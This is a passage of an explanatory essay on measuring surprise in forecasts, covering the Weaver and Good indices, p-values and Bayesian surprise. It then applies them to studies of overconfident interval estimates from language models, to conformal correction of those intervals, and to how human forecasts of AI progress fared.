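Good thought surprise was useful because it makes people reconsider an assumption and look for another hypothesis. This also explains why thirteen spades seems special. Suppose the player thought there was one chance in a million that someone had stacked the deck to deal them thirteen spades. After they pick up that hand, the odds are about 635,000 to 1 that someone did. If they pick up a mixed hand instead, they could also imagine a plot to deal them exactly those cards. Since they had no more reason to expect that hand than any other, they would have to divide the one chance in a million among 635 billion possible plots, and the odds against a plot would still be about a million to one.

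A high index doesn't measure how strongly the outcome supports another hypothesis. Suppose an outcome is exactly at the .99 fractile of a normal forecast, which gives a Weaver index of 10.6. The outcome would be only 3.8 times as probable if the forecaster's standard deviation had been twice as large. If these two forecasts are the only possibilities, someone who had thought the wider one 20% likely should now think it 49% likely. That is a good reason to check the forecaster's other ranges, but it is far from enough to show overconfidence.

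A surprising outcome is even weaker evidence if someone found it by searching a long record. A calibrated forecaster who makes fifty independent normal forecasts has a 64% chance of seeing at least one outcome with an index of 10.6 or more.

### P-values, surprisal and Bayesian surprise

The p-value, or tail probability, is the chance of an outcome at least as extreme as the one that occurred. In the example of X = e², the chance of a value at least that high is 2.3% on either scale, because taking logarithms doesn't change which values are higher. This makes the p-value safer when nobody can justify a particular scale. But it requires outcomes that can be ordered from less to more extreme, and it can miss surprises in the middle. Suppose a forecaster expects a gas price close to either $4 or $9, and almost certainly nothing in between. A price of $6.50 would then be very surprising, and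 its Weaver index is high because its density is very low. Yet the chance of a price at least that high is about half, so the p-value doesn't show the surprise.

Howard (2009), in *Significance testing with no alternative hypothesis*, proposes a modified p-value for testing a model when no rival is available. The test rejects the model if the result is surprising compared with what else might have happened. The modified p-value is always larger than the ordinary one, so the test rejects fewer models at the same threshold.

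*Rothman Responds to "Surprise!"* (Rothman, 2021) uses "surprise index" for the S-value, which differs from both Weaver's index and the miss rate. The S-value is the p-value converted to bits by taking −log₂. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 4.3 bits, slightly more surprising than four heads in a row from a fair coin.

Plain surprisal is the negative log probability of what happened, without Good's subtraction of the expected surprisal. Every bridge hand has a surprisal of 39.2 bits, so surprisal measures rarity, which Weaver wanted to separate from surprise. But surprisal is better than Good's index for comparing forecasters. Someone who always says 50% and someone who says 90% and is right 90% of the time both average zero on Good's logarithmic index. Their average surprisals, in natural logs, are 0.69 and 0.33, so the forecaster who knows more has the lower average.

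Bayesian surprise measures how much an outcome changes someone's beliefs. *A Computational Theory of Surprise* (Baldi, 2002) defines it as the relative entropy (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the person's beliefs about the possible models before and after seeing the data. Baldi's example is the "snow" on an untuned television. Each frame is a random pattern with an enormous surprisal. The first frames also have high Bayesian surprise, because the viewer was expecting a picture. Within seconds the viewer accepts that the screen is showing snow, and further frames barely change that belief, so their Bayesian surprise is close to zero. Baldi shows that, in simple cases, the Bayesian surprise from each new observation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations already seen.

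Bayesian surprise is closest to Good's purpose, since it directly measures how much an outcome changes someone's mind. But it requires a list of rival models and a probability for each, and most published forecasts don't include these. The Weaver and logarithmic indices can be calculated from the forecast alone.

### Whether overconfident people feel surprised

People whose 98% ranges miss 40% of the time should often be surprised and learn to widen their ranges. In *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, Moore and Schatz (2020) tested whether this happens. In their first study, 446 people guessed the weights of five strangers from photographs and said how likely each guess was to be within ten pounds of the true weight. They were 66% confident on average and right 36% of the time. After learning the true weight, they rated their surprise from 0 to 100, averaging 61 when they were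 wrong and 29 when they were right. Higher confidence went with more surprise after wrong guesses and less surprise after right ones.

The pattern nearly vanished in the second study, when Moore and Schatz measured confidence by the width of people's 50% intervals instead of on a seven-point scale. Among wrong answers, narrower intervals didn't predict more surprise. People who gave wider intervals even tended to say they were more confident. Moore and Schatz suggest that two effects may have cancelled out, with confident people surprised to be wrong and people with wide intervals surprised that even those had missed.

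Half the questions in that study asked people to guess the number on a bingo ball drawn from a cage of 100. Every ball has a Weaver index of 1, yet people reported more surprise when the number fell outside their interval than when it fell inside (3.3 versus 2.4 out of 7). They seem to have grouped the balls into "inside my range" and "outside my range", and some surprise makes sense under that grouping. For the third study, Moore and Schatz replaced the balls with the number of heads in ten coin flips, so that some results would be surprising in themselves. Five heads has a Weaver index of 0.7, and zero heads has an index of 180.

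In the third study, some of the 151 participants also predicted how surprised they would be. They reported more surprise than predicted when they were wrong (4.8 out of 7, against a predicted 3.6) and less when they were right (3.3 against 3.8). They apparently took the possibility of being wrong less seriously than their own probabilities implied.

The evidence that surprise corrects overconfidence is mixed. In the second study, people became less confident after a wrong answer, but how surprised they felt made no further difference. In the third study, people who felt more surprised in one round were less confident in the next. Average confidence fell from 60% in the first round to 53% in the twentieth, while people were right about 50% of the time overall.

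## Applying the indices to AI models' forecasts and to forecasts about AI

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will give a 90% or 99% range for almost any quantity, so researchers can test them much as Alpert and Raiffa tested their students. In three studies from 2025 and 2026, the models' ranges missed the true value far more often than they should have.

### Three tests of models' ranges

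*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten (10¹³ for the pennies), and the model gives its range as two whole-number exponents. On 500 test questions, the 99% ranges of three small, cheap models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model) missed the answer 35% of the time on average, compared with the ideal of 1%.

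Asking GPT-4o-mini for more certainty barely changed how often its ranges missed. It missed 37% of the time with 90% ranges, 41% with 95% ranges and 36% with 99% ranges. The format may explain part of this, because a range could only widen by a factor of ten at a time and the instructions limited each response to 256 tokens (roughly 200 words), which left little room to work through the question.

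*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles, such as the size of the 2025 shortfall in silver supply. The answers were due between September 2025 and January 2026. All the models were trained on earlier data, and they could search about 320,000 news articles before answering. When the models gave ranges that were meant to contain the answer 90% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, missing 20.9% of the time, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, missing 38.5%. The models did worst on large quantities. Most missed less than 20% of the time when the answer was between 1 and 10, but more than 35% when it was above 100,000.

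The worst results come from Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, including health, personality and pay. One question was what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% ranges missed between 56% and 91% of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

The widening factor puts the three studies on one scale.

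| Study | Task | Stated coverage | Miss rate | Widening factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Powers of ten | 99% | 35% on average | 2.8 |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Forecasts from news | 90% | 20.9% to 38.5% | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 95% | 56% to 91% | 3.4 to 17 |

The tasks differ too much to rank the models by these figures. Both 2026 studies tested Claude Opus 4.5. Its widening factor was about 1.5 on the news questions, when it had background information and reasoned at length, and 3.5 on the population statistics.

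Some of the news questions were also easier than real forecasts. Of the three examples Qin and Andriushchenko print, one asks for the rich countries' climate finance pledge and another for the death toll of an air crash. Newspapers had reported both figures before September 2025. Hobor and colleagues deliberately chose statistics that nobody had published in that exact form, but some of their questions were vague. One asks how many Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" without giving a cutoff, so a wrong answer could come from reading the question differently.

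The widening factor also depends on the stated coverage. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the true value about equally often whatever level was requested, so its widening factor rises from 1.8 for 90% ranges to 2.8 for 99% ranges. The news forecasts may look better partly because Qin and Andriushchenko asked for only 90% ranges.

Stronger models that forecast much better have since replaced all of these. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters. The bots trailed by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, after trailing by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But that score depends on knowledge as well as calibration, so a tie doesn't establish how often outcomes would fall outside the bots' 90% ranges.

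### Whether more reasoning helps

Many models can generate more or less reasoning before they answer. On the news questions, Claude Opus 4.5's miss rate fell from 35% at low effort to 27% at high effort. The drop was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (30% to 27%) and Gemini 3 Pro (37% to 35%), while GPT-5.1 missed 23% at low effort, 22% at medium and 24% at high. With 1,000 questions, changes of one or two points could easily be chance.

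Hobor and colleagues found that the models gave wider ranges, relative to their estimates, at higher effort. But when they pooled the models, the wider ranges didn't contain the true value significantly more often. Some models answered fewer and easier questions at low effort, which makes the effort levels hard to compare. DeepSeek-Reasoner used up its allowance and failed to give a valid answer 89% of the time.

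The two results may be compatible. The news forecasters had background information to reason about, whereas a model that hasn't learned a health statistic can't recover it by thinking longer. But supplying information doesn't always help. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, web search raised Claude Sonnet's median error by 140% and Gemini Pro's by 77%.

### Correcting ranges with past errors

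Someone who knows how badly a model's ranges have missed in the past can widen the next one accordingly, and conformal correction is a way to choose how much. Epstein and colleagues used a version with four steps.

1. Collect n questions with known answers, called the calibration set, and ask the model for a range on each.
2. Measure how far each true value lies beyond the nearest limit. If it lies inside the range, the distance is negative.
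3. Sort the distances from smallest to largest and take the one in position k, where k is the stated coverage times (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Move both limits of every new range outwards by that distance.

Suppose a model has given 90% ranges for 19 past gas prices. Then k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the correction is the second-largest distance. If that distance is $1.50, a new range of $5 to $8 widens to $3.50 to $9.50.

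This works because, if the new question is like the old ones, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. So it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the widened range contains the truth. The argument doesn't require a bell curve or a competent model.

On FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the stated level and improved the interval score by 25% for 90% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges. (The abstract gives 54%, but the published scores work out at 59%.) The gain for 99% ranges is so large because the original ranges missed by a wide margin. Each power of ten outside a 99% range adds a penalty of 200 points, and the average score before correction was about 293. With 35% of ranges missing, the true value must have been about four powers of ten beyond the limit in an average miss.

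The correction can make a range too wide to use. Hobor and colleagues made the correction proportional to the width of each range, and say that their ranges had to become two to five times as wide. Their formula actually makes them four to ten times as wide, because the corrected range extends two to five times the original width on each side of the estimate. A range of 10 percentage points would become 40 to 100 points wide, which for a percentage may rule out almost nothing.

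They also recommend at least 15 calibration questions for each model and subject. That is slightly too few to guarantee 95% coverage, since even a range set by the largest of 15 distances guarantees only 15/16, or about 94%. A 95% range needs at least 19 questions, and a 99% range needs at least 99.

The guarantee also depends on future questions resembling the calibration set, and in forecasting they often don't. *TEMPER* (2026), which describes a statistical model for forecasting time series, reports a test in which researchers computed a correction from earlier forecasts and applied it to later ones. Coverage rose from 54% to 83%, short of the 90% target. This is only weak evidence that the guarantee failed, because there were 24 forecasts and a method with true coverage of 90% would do that badly about one time in five. But the problem is a real danger for anyone forecasting AI, because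 errors from a year of slow progress would give too small a correction for a year of fast progress.

### Why the ranges are too narrow

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel", in which a model has inferred a full probability distribution for the answer but works with only a slice of it each time someone asks. The slice contains a fixed share of the probability, β, and its position varies at random. The model then gives correct limits for that slice.

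If the full distribution is sound, coverage should equal the stated coverage times β. With β = 0.65, the ranges should contain the truth 59% of the time at a stated 90%, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained it 63%, 59% and 64% of the time. These results fit the prediction fairly well, but they fit at least as well with the model giving much the same range whatever the percentage.

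The news forecasts rule out another simple explanation, that models make every range too narrow by the same factor. On a bell curve, if ranges needed to be 1.5 times as wide, their actual coverage would fall 19 percentage points short of a stated 80% but only 14 points short of a stated 95%. In the three models Qin and Andriushchenko tested, the shortfall instead grew as the stated coverage rose. The tunnel would produce this pattern, and so would a habit of widening ranges too little when asked for higher coverage.

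Asking a model the same question repeatedly would be a better test. If the slice moves, the model's limits should differ noticeably each time, and their spread should reveal the full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove that this would work under their assumptions but report no experiment. They dropped a related method of repeated sampling because of its cost. If a model kept giving the same range and still missed a third of the time, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

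The tunnel can't explain all the misses. In Hobor and colleagues' study, the median estimate on questions from an American health survey was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. A model whose distribution is centred that far from the truth would often miss even if it used the whole distribution.

Training may be another cause of overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On multiple-choice questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 6 percentage points before this training to 22 after it, when the models answered in the usual chat format. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, by an average of 27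 points on one measure of confidence.

This could happen alongside a perception tunnel. Asking the same models for numerical ranges before and after assistant training would show whether the training narrows those ranges.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

There is less evidence on human forecasts about AI, because few people published ranges for questions that have since resolved. The best-known early case began in August 2021, when the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, to forecast the best AI scores on four benchmarks (standard tests). *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first set of forecasts with the results.

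For June 2022, the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. Both results were above the forecasters' 90% ranges. The other two results were within the ranges. Progress was slightly faster than expected on recognizing actions in video and slower than expected on resisting deliberately misleading images.

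A calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of four independent 90% ranges about 5% of the time. However, Hypermind's software limited how wide some ranges could be, and one participant, Eli Lifland, thought there was a 40% chance that this alone had caused the MMLU miss, at least in Lifland's own forecast. The MATH result also appeared on the day the question closed, and it wouldn't have counted if it had appeared a day later.

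Some forecasters did better the next year. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH and MMLU results fell near the middle of Steinhardt's own forecasts, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. Hypermind's forecasters gave a range that included the MATH result, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with 169 participants, including experts in the subjects and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions). The institute later scored the first 38 questions to resolve, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given it 24.6%.

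The most surprising result was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. If the only two outcomes are "by July 2025" and "later", the Weaver index for the superforecasters is

(0.023² + 0.977²) / 0.023 = 41.5

The experts' index is 9.8. Both this figure and the superforecasters' depend heavily on how outcomes are grouped. If the superforecasters' remaining 97.7% had been spread evenly over the next twenty years, with each year counted as a separate outcome, their index would be 2.1. The two-outcome version is better for testing whether they underestimated the chance of early success. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, so the result wasn't a fluke of one year's problems.

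More recent forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with results at the end of 2025. Across five benchmarks, the median was too high on one and too low on four, though almost exact on two of those four. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

Across these three sets, forecasts were too low on 11 of 13 measures of AI capability. Most of these comparisons record only the direction of the error, so they can't be used to calculate a miss rate. But errors mostly in one direction suggest that the forecasts were centered too low, not just too narrow.

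The direction also depends on who was forecasting. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised the estimate to about 75%.

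### Questions that fail together

Eleven out of 13 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the questions are far from independent. MATH and MMLU each appear in two of the three sets, and better language models raise scores on many tests at once. A fair coin would give 11 or more heads in 13 tosses only 1% of the time, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the correlated-errors formula makes the 13 questions worth about two independent ones.

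Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, calls how to count related questions an unsolved problem in *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* and proposes giving questions different weights. Five questions about the same benchmark might then count as little more than one. Whoever sets the weights has to do so before the results are known, because otherwise they could pick weights that favour a particular forecaster.

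Adding other kinds of question helps only if the analyst also looks at each kind separately. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis of 69 resolved Metaculus questions about AI. It found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, because forecasts that were too low for benchmark scores cancelled out forecasts that were too high for computing power and numbers of research papers. When forecasts were too high, the truth was more likely to fall below the .10 fractile than between the .10 fractile and the median. For a calibrated forecaster, the truth should fall between the .10 fractile and the median four times as often as below the .10 fractile, so these forecasts were probably overprecise as well as too high.

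Forecasts in the Epoch AI survey also erred in both directions. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

### Dates that resolve unevenly

Forecasts of when something will happen create a different problem. An event that comes before the earliest date in someone's range counts as a miss immediately, but one that comes too late can't be counted as a miss until the latest date has passed, which may take decades.

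Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 90% ranges of 2030 to 2060 for a hundred different events. Five happen before 2030, and ten more from 2030 to 2032. Anyone who scores only the events that have happened by the end of 2032 will find five misses out of 15, a miss rate of 33%, and all five will have come sooner than expected. The forecaster's true miss rate is 10%, but the five late misses won't show until after 2060.

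The remedy is to choose a date and count every event, including those that haven't happened. By the end of 2029, five of the hundred events should have happened, and five did, so the forecaster looks calibrated. Similarly, a fair test of the superforecasters would include the Olympiad result and everything else to which they gave about a 2% chance by 2025. The institute notes that many of the tournament's unlikely events did not occur.

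Yes-or-no questions with distant deadlines have the same flaw. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, asked 277 experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. About a year later, OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem (Live Science, September 2026).

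The experts thought a solution more likely than not, so the forecast wasn't a miss, and its Weaver index is only 0.87. The speed may well have surprised them, but measuring that would require the probability they gave to a solution by 2026. If the panel had given 60% to a hundred such questions, any that resolved before 2040 would resolve as "yes", so scoring only those would make even calibrated experts look as if they had underestimated AI.

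Median dates can pass sooner, but they are a weak test of any one forecast. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an expert survey and judged that AI had not matched people at telephone banking by the median date of 2022, or a fluent amateur at translation by the median date of 2023. Half of all events should come after a calibrated forecaster's median dates, so only a long list of such dates can reveal a bias.

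Questions with short deadlines avoid most of the delay because they resolve soon whether the answer is yes or no. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a record of each forecaster's accuracy. But that record may not show whom to trust about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100.
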